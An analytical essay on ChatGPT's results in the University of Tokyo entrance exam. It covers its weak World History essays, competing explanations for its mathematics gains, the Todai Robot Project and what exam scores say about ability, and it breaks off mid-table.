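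The division is also somewhat artificial. In the limit question, a model that can't find the lower bound has failed to solve part of the problem, even if it has the right number. Training that rewards complete proofs would help a model both find the bound and write up the solution, and a model that can spot a gap in its own argument will also catch some wrong answers. If "better proofs" includes these effects, it probably explains most of the 82-point gain. This fits the markers' comments, the failures on the USAMO and the rapid progress at the IMO. But it is an inference, since neither o1's answers nor OpenAI's training methods are public.

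## Why history essays stayed weak

Kawaijuku's teachers found GPT-5.2 Thinking's mathematics answers close to model solutions but gave it only 25 percent in World History. They said it had "knowledge but weak logical connections" (Asia Business Daily's translation). Both papers require written arguments, so its skill at justifying each step in a proof evidently did not extend to history essays.

### What the World History paper asks for

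The exam paper has three questions, according to *World History*, an article by Sakamoto, Takada and Ishioroshi on getting a program to answer them. The first asks for a long essay of about 400 to 600 Japanese characters. The second asks for several short essays, from a few dozen to 150 characters each. The third asks for about ten names or terms.

The long essay often comes with a list of terms that applicants have to use. In 2005 the university asked how events during the Second World War affected the world up to the 1950s, and applicants had to use and underline eight terms. *Overview of the NTCIR-13 QA Lab-3 Task* (Shibuki, Sakamoto and colleagues), which reports on a 2017 competition for programs that answer exam questions, gives the question in English. The organisers counted 100 Japanese characters as 50 English words, so an essay of this kind is about 200 to 300 words long in English,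 or 25 to 38 words for each of the eight terms.

The table shows one way to connect the terms to the question.

| Required term | During the war | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Charter | Britain and the United States set out aims for the post-war order | The Allies found the United Nations |
| Constitution of Japan | Japan loses and the Allies occupy it | Its new constitution renounces war |
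| Taiwan | Nationalists and Communists compete for power while China fights Japan | The Nationalists lose the civil war and retreat to Taiwan |
| Kim Il-Sung | Soviet troops enter the north of Korea as Japan surrenders | Kim leads North Korea and invades the South |
| East Germany | The Allies occupy Germany from both sides | Two German states form in 1949 |
| EEC (European Economic Community) | France and Germany fight each other again | Both join a common market to make another war less likely |
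| Auschwitz, Palestinian refugees | Germany murders Europe's Jews | Support grows for a Jewish state, and the war over its creation drives out Palestinians |

An applicant could write that the Nazis murdered about a million people at Auschwitz and that the 1948 war created Palestinian refugees. Both statements are true and contain the required terms, but they don't answer the question. The answer in the last row of the table has hardly any more facts, but it earns more marks because it explains how one event helped cause the other.

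In a statement about another year's exam, the University of Tokyo explains what it wanted from a question on a 1964 speech by U Thant, then UN Secretary-General. Applicants had to use concrete cases from the 1960s to show how much newly independent countries in Asia and Africa had struggled. They also had to explain how the economic divide between rich and poor countries arose and how people had tried to close it. The university wanted them to add historical substance to U Thant's remarks, so a good summary of the speech would not have been enough.

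Toshin faulted the models' Japanese history answers for summarising the documents. Its teachers wondered whether the concrete detail in the documents had drawn the models away from the general terms that examiners expect. Suppose a document describes villagers who meet, agree on rules and punish thieves themselves. A summary would repeat these details, while a historian would recognise a *sō*, the self-governing village of late medieval Japan, and explain why such villages arose when they did.

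### What the low score cost

If ChatGPT's 25 percent score covers all 60 points for World History, it lost 45 points there, or 46 percent of the 98 it lost across the humanities exam. If it had matched Gemini's 80 percent, it would have scored 485 in total and beaten the best humanities student by 51 points, about the same as its lead in the sciences. This assumes that LifePrompt counted World History in the total, which no published account confirms.

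World History may not have counted toward the totals. Asia Business Daily mentions 11 subjects at each university, but a humanities applicant and a science applicant at Tokyo sit at most nine different papers between them, even if their two Japanese papers count separately. LifePrompt therefore probably had marks for at least two subjects that it didn't need for the totals.

The model would also have lost fewer points if, as Kyodo News reported, the 25 percent covers only the essays. That version is easier to believe. The University of Tokyo's sample answers to the ten short questions include Goguryeo, Ivan III and Zapata, names that GPT-5.2 almost certainly knows. The points for each question are not public, but if the short answers were worth 20 in all, a model that got them right would score 33 percent from those alone.

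The next table shows how many points ChatGPT would lose under each reading. The figures are based on the roughly 157 points it earned in Japanese, history and geography together, and on the assumption that at most 90 of those came from Japanese, in line with its estimated score on the science version of the Japanese paper. The middle two rows are for the case where ChatGPT got every short answer right.

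| Meaning of the 25 percent | World History points | Points lost | Share of the missing 98 | Least it needed in its other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole subject | 15 | 45 | 46% | 52 of 60 |
| Essays only, short answers worth 10 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 38% | 44.5 of 60 |
| Essays only, short answers worth 20 | 30 | 30 | 31% | 37 of 60 |
| Subject left out of the total | not counted | 0 | 0% | 67 of 120, over two subjects |

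The first row is the least likely because it requires a very high score in geography. ChatGPT could have lost at most 45 points in World History, and probably lost closer to 30 or 40, if LifePrompt counted the subject at all.

### Earlier programs had the same trouble

Long before ChatGPT, the Todai Robot Project, led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, worked from 2011 to 2016 on programs to take the Tokyo exam. In NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), Yusuke Miyao, who worked on the project, called the national multiple-choice test the easier of the two stages. That test has clear right and wrong answers, which also makes it easier to grade.

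The project supported a series of competitions called QA Lab, in which teams of researchers entered programs that answered real questions about world history. In the second round, the best program scored 76 out of 100 on multiple-choice questions but only 9 out of 26 on essays. The organisers therefore divided the essay task into stages for the third round, in 2017. Teams could enter a program that found relevant passages, one that turned supplied passages into an essay, or one that did both.

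Human experts marked the essays. The organisers also had people rate them on a four-level scale for grammar, repetition, clear references, fluency and coherence. Ratings for coherence and clear references were generally low. Shibuki and colleagues report that even when the programs received points that experts had picked out of model essays, as they did in one task, their content scores were higher than with other material but still low. The researchers suspected that essays built from supplied passages lacked unity.

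Most of these programs chose sentences from textbooks or Wikipedia and shortened them, so their failures can't explain the failures of a model that writes its own text. But the results suggest that knowing what belongs in an essay is only a small part of writing it. The organisers also wondered afterwards whether the human markers had been too strict.

### Training on work that no program can check

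The usual explanation for the weak essays is that reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and ChatGPT's marks on the Tokyo exam fit that description.

A developer can still train a model on open-ended work by turning a marking scheme into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues did this for medical and science questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They wrote a list of weighted criteria for each question and had a language model judge which ones an answer met. On medical questions, this worked better than training on a single overall rating.

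QA Lab shows how hard it is to build such a reward for history essays. Experts wrote model essays, and the organisers broke these into weighted points of content. People then checked which points a program's essay contained. The organisers also tried a simpler score that counted words shared with the model essays, and invited teams to enter their own marking programs. The table gives Shibuki and colleagues' figures for the rank correlation between each method's scores and the human experts' marks. A value of 1 means both put the essays in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

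| Way of scoring | Japanese, first phase | Japanese, second phase | English, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted points of content | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Words shared with model essays | 0.68 | 0.62 | −0.26 |
| Best marking program from a team | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Even marks based on a careful list of contents agreed only moderately with the experts' marks in Japanese, and hardly at all in English. These numbers are rough because few teams submitted essays. Today's language models are also far better at reading essays than the marking programs of 2017.

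Scoring essays against a list of facts would be a poor way to reward a model, even if the grader made no mistakes. Suppose the model earns a point for each correct fact in an essay on the 2005 question. Once all its essays contain every fact on the list, they get the same reward, so training no longer favors an essay that links the facts over one that only lists them.

The marking scheme would have to reward the links between facts, which requires a marker that can tell a real explanation from two facts joined by "therefore". DeepSeek trained a marker of roughly this kind for proofs, using scores from mathematicians. This would be harder for history because two historians may disagree about how much Auschwitz mattered to the founding of Israel, while mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step in a proof follows.

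Two results from the same exam count against this explanation. ChatGPT scored about 90 percent in English, which includes a composition that no simple program can mark. Gemini, also a reasoning model, scored about 80 percent in World History.

Checkable rewards may well explain why both models scored lower in history than in mathematics, but not the gap of 55 percentage points between the two models, since both had reasoning training. Google may have trained Gemini more on essays, or started from a model that already wrote better ones. Nikkei attributed such differences to each model's training data and characteristics, which is probably true but too general to help much.

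### Length, style and luck

ChatGPT's answers may have been too long partly because the University of Tokyo sets some limits only in lines, although Asia Business Daily doesn't report which subjects the over-long answers were in. For those questions, ChatGPT had to guess how many characters fit on a line, unless LifePrompt's images showed the answer sheet. Toshin counts 30 characters to a line, so twenty lines hold 600, but a model that assumed 40 to a line would write 800.

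Language models also have difficulty counting characters, because they write in tokens, and one token can represent several Japanese characters or only part of one. But Gemini had the same difficulty, and the markers' main complaint was about logic. Excess length could explain most of the lost marks only if Kawaijuku gave little or no credit to essays over the character limit.

The two faults may still be connected. A writer with 600 characters and eight required terms has an average of 75 characters per term. A full description of Auschwitz or the Atlantic Charter quickly uses up that space, and the links are then the easiest thing to leave out.

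ChatGPT may also have written in the wrong style. OpenAI tunes it to help users, who often want separate, clearly labelled points, but a Tokyo essay has to be one continuous argument. LifePrompt's prompts are not public, so it is unclear whether they included what Kawaijuku's teachers were looking for.

Luck also plays a larger part in World History than in the science mathematics paper, because a single long essay carries a large part of the marks, while the mathematics paper spreads its marks over six questions. A model that misreads the period or theme of the essay can lose most of the essay's marks, and might not make the same mistake on a second attempt.

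Toshin's results suggest that such a low score was not inevitable. If GPT-5.2 did about as well in English and Japanese as in LifePrompt's test and again scored 15 out of 60 (25 percent) in World History, it would have needed at least 59 out of 60 in its other history or geography subject to reach Toshin's 80 percent. So if Toshin counted World History, the model almost certainly scored above 25 percent in it. Besides the character limits and possibly more lenient marking, the reason may be that the model wrote better answers.

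## Other explanations for the rise, and how to tell them apart

Better written proofs probably explain most of the 82 points that ChatGPT gained in science mathematics between 2025 and 2026. But GPT-5.2 Thinking may also have read the questions more accurately than o1, or had more knowledge to draw on. Chance and differences in the exam paper or the marking could have affected the score too. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern in the marks, so we can set rough limits on how much most of them contributed.

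### Reading the questions

LifePrompt gave GPT-5.2 Thinking the 2026 questions as images, but the form in which o1 received the 2025 questions is not public. If o1 also worked from images, it could have lost marks by misreading them. For example, a model that read x^(1/n) as x/n in the 2025 limit question would have found no finite limit.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking makes roughly half as many errors as GPT-5.1 Thinking when reading charts and software screens. The table gives OpenAI's results on tests that use images or video. In some of these tests, the model could also run Python code.

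| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, charts from scientific papers, no tools | 67.0% | 82.1% |
| CharXiv, with Python | 80.3% | 88.7% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, software screenshots, with Python | 64.2% | 86.3% |
| MMMU Pro, university-level questions with pictures, with Python | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Video MMMU, questions about videos, no tools | 82.9% | 85.9% |

MMMU Pro, the benchmark most like an entrance exam, shows almost no gain. But GPT-5.1 was much newer than o1, so the improvement since o1 was probably larger than any of these figures.

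If poor image reading had been o1's main problem, it should have done worst on the papers with the most figures. Physics and chemistry questions rely heavily on diagrams and graphs, while Tokyo's mathematics questions are mostly text and formulas. o1's science mark is not public, but if it did about as well in English and Japanese as GPT-5.2 Thinking did a year later, it scored about 74 out of 120 in science. That is 62 percent, nearly twice its percentage in mathematics and too high for a model that misread most pages.

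The models still had trouble with figures in Toshin's 2026 test. But GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in mathematics working from LifePrompt's images, so the mathematics exam can't have required much skill with figures.

The six mathematics questions are worth an average of 20 points each, so o1 would lose about 20 points by misreading one. Image reading is unlikely to explain more than that in mathematics. It may have contributed more to the roughly 40 points that ChatGPT gained in written Japanese, English and science.

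### Knowledge and better Japanese

A newer model may have learned from more text or better Japanese text. This should help most in history and Japanese and least in mathematics, where applicants need only the school syllabus. The 2026 marks show the opposite pattern, with full marks in mathematics and the weakest results in history and Japanese.

In OpenAI's own tests, knowledge scores also changed little between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking. On MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 14 languages, the score rose from 89.5 to 89.6 percent. With web search off, the share of ChatGPT answers without a factual error rose from 87.3 to 88.0 percent. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose more, from 25.7 to 34.5 percent, but those questions require reasoning as well as knowledge. As with images, OpenAI published no comparison with o1.

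Language probably mattered more in 2024. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, mentions reports that GPT could pass the country's medical licensing exam if researchers translated the questions into English first. GPT-4 may therefore have lost marks throughout the Tokyo exam because of weak Japanese. By 2025, language was much less of a handicap. o1 scored 91 percent on the Common Test, whose questions are long, so it could surely follow a mathematics question of a few lines.

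Knowledge and language together probably explain at most a few of the 82 points. Outside mathematics, they could explain much of the 7-point gain on the Common Test and some of the 40-point gain on the other written papers.

### An easier paper

If the exam had become easier, human applicants' scores should have risen too, but the best total in Natural Sciences III fell from 473 in 2025 to 453 in 2026.

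This drop alone is weak evidence because it depends on one exceptional student each year. In the University of Tokyo's figures for 2025, the best total in that track rose although the average fell. The passing lines, which reflect many more people, also fell in 2026, by 8 to 23 points in the sciences. Toshin's view that the science mathematics paper was harder is consistent with these declines.

If the papers became harder for ChatGPT by the same 8 to 23 points, the 129-point rise in its science total understates its improvement, which would be 137 to 152 points.

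But a paper that is harder for people isn't necessarily harder for a language model. Applicants have an average of 25 minutes for each mathematics question, so they can lose marks on a long calculation even when they know how to do it. Toshin's models finished the whole paper in under 20 minutes. A question that needs a sketch or one unusual idea may take a good applicant less effort than a model. The 2025 paper could have contained more questions of the kind that were difficult for o1.

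Nobody has published o1's score on the 2026 paper, which would settle whether an easier paper explains any of the rise. The human results make this unlikely, but the papers could still differ in difficulty by one question, or about 20 points, in either direction.

### More generous marking

Kawaijuku's teachers almost certainly knew that an AI had written the answers, since some of them compared its work with the previous year's. Teachers who expect a new model to be better may give it credit for a step in a proof that it didn't fully justify. Others may grade an AI more strictly than they would a student.

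*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) gives some idea of how much marking can vary, using language models as the markers. Six model configurations answered 24 written questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six then marked every answer three times, using the official solution and marking criteria where the exam boards had published them. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in marks, compared with only 0.2 percent for differences between the markers.

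The official solution had the largest effect on the marking. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the marking criteria but left the solution, and the marks hardly changed. Removing the solution as well raised the average mark by 7.4 percent of the points available, and agreement between markers fell from 0.89 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable.

An increase of 7.4 percent would be worth about 9 points on the Tokyo mathematics paper and 33 points on all the written papers combined. Kawaijuku's teachers have long experience with this exam, and they compared ChatGPT's mathematics answers with model solutions, so their marks should vary less than that. For marking alone to explain the rise, a panel would have to give 120 points to work that would have earned 38 a year earlier, even though some of the teachers were the same.

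Generous marking should also have raised scores in every written subject, especially in essays, where markers have more freedom, yet GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 25 percent in World History. In mathematics, marking might account for 10 points of the change, but it could just as easily have made the improvement look 10 points smaller than it was.

### Answers from training data or the web

The version of GPT-5.2 released in December 2025 predates the exam, so it cannot have learned the questions in training. Its training data probably included older Tokyo papers with solutions, but o1 could also have been trained on them, and human applicants practise on past papers too.

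The model could have used a search engine to find answers to the written papers. LifePrompt blocked web access in January, but it is unclear whether the block also applied to those papers.

The marks suggest that ChatGPT did not copy published answers. Cram schools publish model answers for both history and mathematics, so a model with access to them should have done well in both. Its score of 25 percent in World History is hard to explain if it could find a good essay online. Endo also dates the 2025 test to March, when solutions were already online, and a model that had found them would not have scored 38 in mathematics.

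Toshin ran its test on the exam days, before solutions had time to spread, so it is a more direct check for copying, although Toshin published no mark for science mathematics. GPT-5.2 scored at least 80 percent on the science papers, or 352 of 440 points. In LifePrompt's test it earned about 276 points outside mathematics. If it did equally well on those papers for Toshin, it must have scored at least 76 points in mathematics, twice o1's score. Copying could then explain at most 44 points of the 82-point rise, and the evidence from history suggests the figure is probably close to zero.

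### Luck

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so its score changes from one attempt to the next. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which compares models over 30 attempts, reports that scores varied even when each model always picked the most likely token. The models' scores also overlapped so much that a single attempt by each could reverse their ranking.

A model's score varies much more from one attempt to the next when a test has few questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), nine models each attempted sets of mathematics problems 20 times. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical attempt falls from the average, was between 5 and 15 percentage points. The variation was especially large on two contests with only 30 and 40 problems. In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), the standard deviation was below 5 points over eight attempts at AIME problems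 and below 2 on the larger GPQA science test. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives 0.2 points or less for some of the largest tests.

Repeating a small test a few times may not be enough to get a stable score. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), even the averages of two sets of five attempts at the AIME can differ.

Stronger models may score more consistently across attempts. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, attempted 50 computer tasks five times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. It fully completed 42 tasks every time and never fully completed six, so full completion varied between attempts on only two tasks.

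The Tokyo mathematics paper has just six questions, which leaves more room for luck than any of these tests. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose each question is worth 20 points, and the model has the same probability p of solving each one and scores nothing if it fails. Then:

standard deviation of the score = 20 × √(6 × p × (1 − p))

For p = 0.5, this is about 24 points. A score of 38 corresponds to roughly two solved questions and 120 to all six. The table shows how likely each result would be for models of different ability.

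| Chance of solving each question | Average score | Two or fewer solved | All six solved | Both results, in two separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 | 74% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 60 | 34% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 84 | 7% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 108 | 0.1% | 53% | 0.07% |

The last column gives the probability that a model which had not improved would score as o1 did one year and as GPT-5.2 Thinking did the next. It is below 1 percent for every value of p, so luck can't explain the whole rise.

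Luck could explain a fair part of the rise, though. Suppose o1 would have averaged 60 points over many attempts and GPT-5.2 Thinking 108. The real improvement would then be 48 points, and bad luck in 2025 followed by good luck in 2026 would account for the other 34. Using the table's figures, the chance of both is 34 percent times 53 percent, or nearly one in five. The effect of luck is probably smaller than this, because partial credit evens out the scores and because a model solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never.

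The totals out of 550 are steadier, because good luck on one paper partly cancels out bad luck on another. If the standard deviation on each written paper is 5 percent of its marks, the standard deviation of the total is about 11 points. ChatGPT's 50-point lead over the best science applicant is more than four times that, so one attempt would be enough to show that it did better. It would probably still lead in the humanities on a second attempt, where it was 18 points ahead. o1 passed Natural Sciences III by only 5.3 points and could easily have failed on another attempt. Luck could also easily explain the seven-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini in the sciences.

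### The missing experiment

The direct way to separate these causes is to give GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5.2 the same exam several times each, and have teachers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The 2026 exam would work well because all three models came out before it, whereas newer models may have been trained on its questions.

A full version would also test each model with thinking on and off, but GPT-4 has no reasoning mode and o1 always reasons before it answers. GPT-5.2 allows the cleanest comparison because developers can set its reasoning effort to any of five levels, from "none" to "xhigh". The core of the experiment would therefore compare GPT-4, o1, GPT-5.2 without thinking and GPT-5.2 at its highest effort.

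Ten attempts by each entrant at the six science mathematics questions would produce 240 solutions. If single attempts had a standard deviation of 18 points, the average of ten would have a standard deviation of about 6, small enough to measure a gap of 82 points with some confidence. Before marking, someone would have to put all the answers into the same layout and mix in some written by human applicants, because headings and phrasing can reveal an AI's work.

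The next table lists changes that would test each explanation.

| Change to the test | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give o1 typed questions, then images | Image reading | o1 scores much higher on the typed version |
| Give o1 the 2025 and 2026 papers | Easier paper | o1 scores much higher on the 2026 paper |
| Mix the original 2025 and 2026 answers and mark them again, blind | Marking | The 82-point gap shrinks |
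| Give GPT-5.2 the 2026 paper with and without web search | Copied answers | Its score falls sharply without search |
| Repeat every attempt ten times | Luck | The two models' scores overlap widely |
| Turn off GPT-5.2's thinking | Test-time compute | Its score falls to about o1's level |

If LifePrompt and Kawaijuku kept the old answers, they could mark them again without running any model. Some of the other tests depend on whether OpenAI still offers GPT-4 and o1. DeepSeek's R1 could stand in for o1, because anyone can download it and it did about as well on the 2025 exam. R1 reads only text, so someone would have to type out the questions, as Toshin did.

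Even this experiment would show only how much GPT-5.2 gains from working at length on the exam, not how much it gains from having learned to reason, because turning off its thinking does not undo its training. Measuring the effect of reasoning training would require the model as it was before that training, which OpenAI has not released. Nor can anyone remove a model's knowledge to see how it would have scored without it.

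### The nearest substitutes

In 2024, OpenAI tested o1, which had reasoning training, and GPT-4o, which did not, on the same AIME questions. But it counted only final answers, and the two models may have differed in more than reasoning training.

There is a little evidence that some of GPT-5.2's improvement did not depend on thinking for longer. OpenAI reports that with thinking turned off (the "none" setting), GPT-5.2 was much better at using software tools than GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave no mathematics scores at that setting.

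Scores can depend heavily on which version of a product someone uses. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports a November 2026 newspaper test of several AI systems on the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's national university entrance exam. Anthropic's paid Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, months after GPT-5.2 Thinking got a perfect score on the harder Tokyo paper. The free version may have done worse because it spent less time thinking, but the systems also differed in their settings and tools, so the test can't show the cause.

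Lin's study of Taiwanese exams comes closest to the missing experiment, because it varied the models' reasoning effort and kept the questions and markers the same. Its 24 questions covered eight subjects, including mathematics, physics, Chinese and geography. They called for short answers, essays and a few drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, earned 79.0 percent of the marks at low effort and 93.4 percent at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored about the same at every effort level.

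Luna's gain would be worth 17 points on a 120-point paper. This is a useful indication of how much more thinking can improve written answers, but a poor guide to the largest improvement possible. Luna started at 79 percent, so it had much less room to improve than o1 did at 32 percent, and Lin's lowest setting still allowed some reasoning. Each configuration also answered the questions only once, so chance may have raised or lowered the measured gain.

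## What a top exam score says about a model's ability

The National Institute of Informatics (NII) began the Todai Robot Project in 2011 ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo). Its goals were a high score on the National Center Test, the Common Test's predecessor, by 2016 and a pass in the Tokyo exam in 2021.

Miyao, one of its leaders, told NII Today that different things are hard for people and for computers. Beating a professional at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is far harder for a person than getting into the University of Tokyo, but it is easier for a computer because the rules of shogi are exact. Miyao thought primary-school questions were even harder for computers, since they rely more on common sense. A child sees almost at once how long a factory that builds three cars a day needs to build 12, but it was hard to get a program of that period to turn the sentence into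 a formula.

### A separate program for each subject

"Todai Robot" was a collective name for many programs. Universities and companies built programs for individual subjects, and the best team's score in each subject counted as the robot's score, according to NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016). World History had two sets of developers, one for multiple-choice questions and one for essays.

The mathematics program worked in two stages, which Nagoya University and NII's *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016) describes. It translated the Japanese question into a formal statement and passed that to a solver. The main solver used quantifier elimination, a method that removes phrases such as "there is a number x" from a statement without changing its meaning. For example:

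there is a real x with x² + ax + 1 = 0 ⟺ a² − 4 ≥ 0

The statement on the right no longer contains x, so the program can output the answer, a ≤ −2 or a ≥ 2. The method works for any question about real numbers that uses only polynomial equations and inequalities. The translation was harder because the same symbols can mean different things depending on the words around them.

In 2016 the robot scored 525 out of 950 on a mock Center Test. NII also tested it on Tokyo-style mock papers in mathematics and World History. The table gives some of the results. A deviation score of 50 is average, and each 10 points is one standard deviation.

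| Mock paper, 2016 | Robot's score | Average human score | Robot's deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center Test, World History | 77 of 100 | 44.8 | 66.3 |
| Center Test, written English | 95 of 200 | 92.9 | 50.5 |
| Center Test, English listening | 14 of 50 | 26.3 | 36.2 |
| Tokyo-style science mathematics | 80 of 120 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| Tokyo-style World History | 16 of 60 | 14.5 | 51.8 |

The robot's score of 80 in science mathematics is more than twice the 38 that o1 got in 2025, although on a different paper. It solved four of the six problems completely and left the other two blank. A year earlier it had scored 20 on another cram school's mock exam, even with full credit assumed for its working. The 60-point rise came from a bigger dictionary, a better parser and a broader solver, and perhaps from more suitable questions. None of this helped with English, where the robot scored 95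 in both 2014 and 2016.

GPT-5.2 Thinking's 25 percent may be an ordinary result on World History essay questions. The people who took the 2016 mock averaged 8.1 of the 40 points for essays, or 20 percent. The comparison is rough, because they were applicants still preparing for the exam and their markers may have been stricter than Kawaijuku's.

### Why the project gave up on Tokyo

NII dropped the Tokyo goal in November 2016. Noriko Arai, the mathematician who led the project, said AI was poor at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum" (The Japan Times, 2016). Based on its mock exam result, the robot had at least an 80 percent chance of admission to some department at 512 of Japan's 584 private universities, but at only 23 of the 172 national and other public universities.

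English was a large part of the problem. Higashinaka, a researcher on the English team, wrote in *英語問題への挑戦から分かった技術的課題* (2017) that the program had stopped improving on questions about more than one sentence. The team had tried deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, but lacked training data. Arai told The Japan Times that further progress would take 15 billion examples of conversation, which she didn't think were worth the money.

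She had doubted from the start that the robot would get in, though about 85 percent of the AI researchers she asked expected a pass by fiscal 2021. In an article for the education company Benesse, she wrote that current and near-future AI could not understand meaning and so could not pass the hardest national universities' exams. AI overcame the English obstacle first, when a system from the telecoms company NTT scored 185 out of 200 on the real Center Test English paper in 2019, according to NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. o1 passed in 2025, three years after the exam the optimists had in mind, so their forecast was closer than hers.

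Arai also wondered how well pupils could read if a program could beat most of them without understanding the questions. For *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines* (2017), Arai, Todo and colleagues tested 1,758 pupils at six public junior high schools, mostly on sentences from textbooks. In one task, pupils read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the youngest year group, 66 percent of pupils did no better than guessing, by a statistical test.

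That figure probably overstates the problem. Pupils had four minutes for each type of question, and a pupil who answers only a few questions can understand some of the sentences and still not score clearly above chance. The group averaged 55 percent correct, well above the one third expected from guessing. Still, many pupils clearly had trouble reading their own textbooks, and Arai turned the project towards teaching people to read.

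Arai remained sceptical of language models. Her 2024 slides for Japan's education ministry, *生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について*, show ChatGPT's answer to a question from the 2022 Tokyo exam. A marker gave it zero because every century in it was wrong. For example, ChatGPT had written that Babur conquered Turkestan in the 13th century, but he conquered northern India in the 16th. Arai saw no fundamental solution to such fabrications. Two years later, Kawaijuku's teachers judged that GPT-5.2 Thinking had the knowledge but connected the facts poorly. OpenAI's error figures show that false statements have become rarer but still occur.

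### What one general model changes

The Todai teams often had to prepare questions so that their programs could read them. For the 2016 physics paper, people rewrote the questions by hand. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), a paper about a program for American school exams, also notes that researchers modified or annotated some Todai questions. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was not built for this exam, worked from images of the pages in every subject.

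The robot's 80 in mathematics was evidence about one solver and the software that prepared its input. GPT-5.2 Thinking's total is evidence of much broader ability, because the same model read the Japanese, chose a method and wrote the explanation. Its marks still ranged from 25 to 100 percent, so a high total does not guarantee competence in any particular subject.

### The calculator comparison

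Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University and head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, was unimpressed by the 2026 result. He told Kyodo News that AI naturally gets high marks because it excels at absorbing existing data, just as a calculator beats people at sums. He thinks people are still better at creating new value, and that universities should rethink exams that test memory and calculation.

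The comparison to a calculator fits the Todai Robot's solver better than it fits GPT-5.2 Thinking. A calculator needs someone to decide what to calculate, and that decision is most of the work on the Tokyo mathematics papers. Full marks also require a written argument that a teacher accepts. The model could not have recalled the answers, because the questions were new. The questions stay within the school syllabus, so it could have recalled the techniques, but good applicants also rely on familiar techniques.

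Kurihara's claim about new value is harder to test because he didn't define "new value". In mathematics, at least, AI was already producing something new. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it said that GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version, had proposed a proof for an open question in statistical learning theory. The researchers verified the proof and had outside experts review it. This was one narrow problem that people had chosen and set up.

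By November 2026 such results had become common. Hokuto Konno (2026), a mathematician at the University of Tokyo, wrote in *AIについての追記*, a note to prospective graduate students, that people would remember 2026 as the year AI's effect on mathematics crossed a threshold. Konno wrote that there were still so many questions nobody had asked an AI that simply asking one could produce a new result.

Konno still sees a role for people, but for different reasons than Kurihara. Konno considers mathematics to be people's understanding of mathematical phenomena, and sees little point in accumulating computer-checked facts that nobody understands. Machines have long been able to solve quadratic equations, but no mathematician would skip learning to solve them, because it is hard to understand what solving an equation means without having solved one. Konno expects people with deep first-hand experience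 of mathematics to lead the field once the easy new results run out.

This argument is a reason for keeping written exams for people, even where a machine gets full marks. Konno judges understanding by whether students can explain every line to someone else without notes, and the Tokyo mathematics paper requires much the same. Kurihara's criticism applies better to exams that reward recall.

The University of Tokyo's first new faculty in about 70 years, 価値創造学部 ("Faculty of Value Creation"), has an admissions process with no written exam, according to Nishioka (2026) in the Toyo Keizai article *東大入試で"動画提出"必須？*. Applicants instead submit a video in English and a record of their activities. The process is meant to find people who can think about social problems, act on them and work with others, which is closer to what Kurihara wants. But an applicant could get AI help with a video script much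 more easily than with an exam in a supervised hall.

Satoshi Endo, LifePrompt's founder, drew on the same scores when he told Kyodo News that AI is developing so fast that companies should adopt it with their operations 10 to 20 years from now in mind. Three annual tests show fast progress, but they are a weak basis for a 20-year plan, and Endo sells the services that such a plan would require. The mathematics exam can't show further progress because the model already has full marks. Tests of actual work are more relevant to his advice.

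### From exam marks to work

When a university admits a student on an exam score, it also assumes the student has abilities the exam doesn't measure. A student who can write a perfect mathematics paper can almost certainly also remember last week's lecture and notice when a task has changed, but a model that writes the same paper may not be able to. The Todai Robot, for example, scored more than two standard deviations above average in Tokyo-style mathematics and more than one below average in English listening, which would be very unusual for a person.

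OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes GDPval, the company's test of how well models do professional work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy, and include making a sales presentation or a schedule for an urgent-care clinic. Expert judges then compare the model's work with a professional's.

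GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9 percent of these comparisons, and the professional did better in the other 29 percent. GPT-5, which had fewer tools, won or tied 38.8 percent. More than half of the improvement came from ties, which rose from about 3 percent to 21 percent, while outright wins rose from 35.5 to 49.8 percent.

The next table compares GPT-5.2 with a later model, GPT-5.4, on GDPval and three tests of using software, with figures from OpenAI.

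| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
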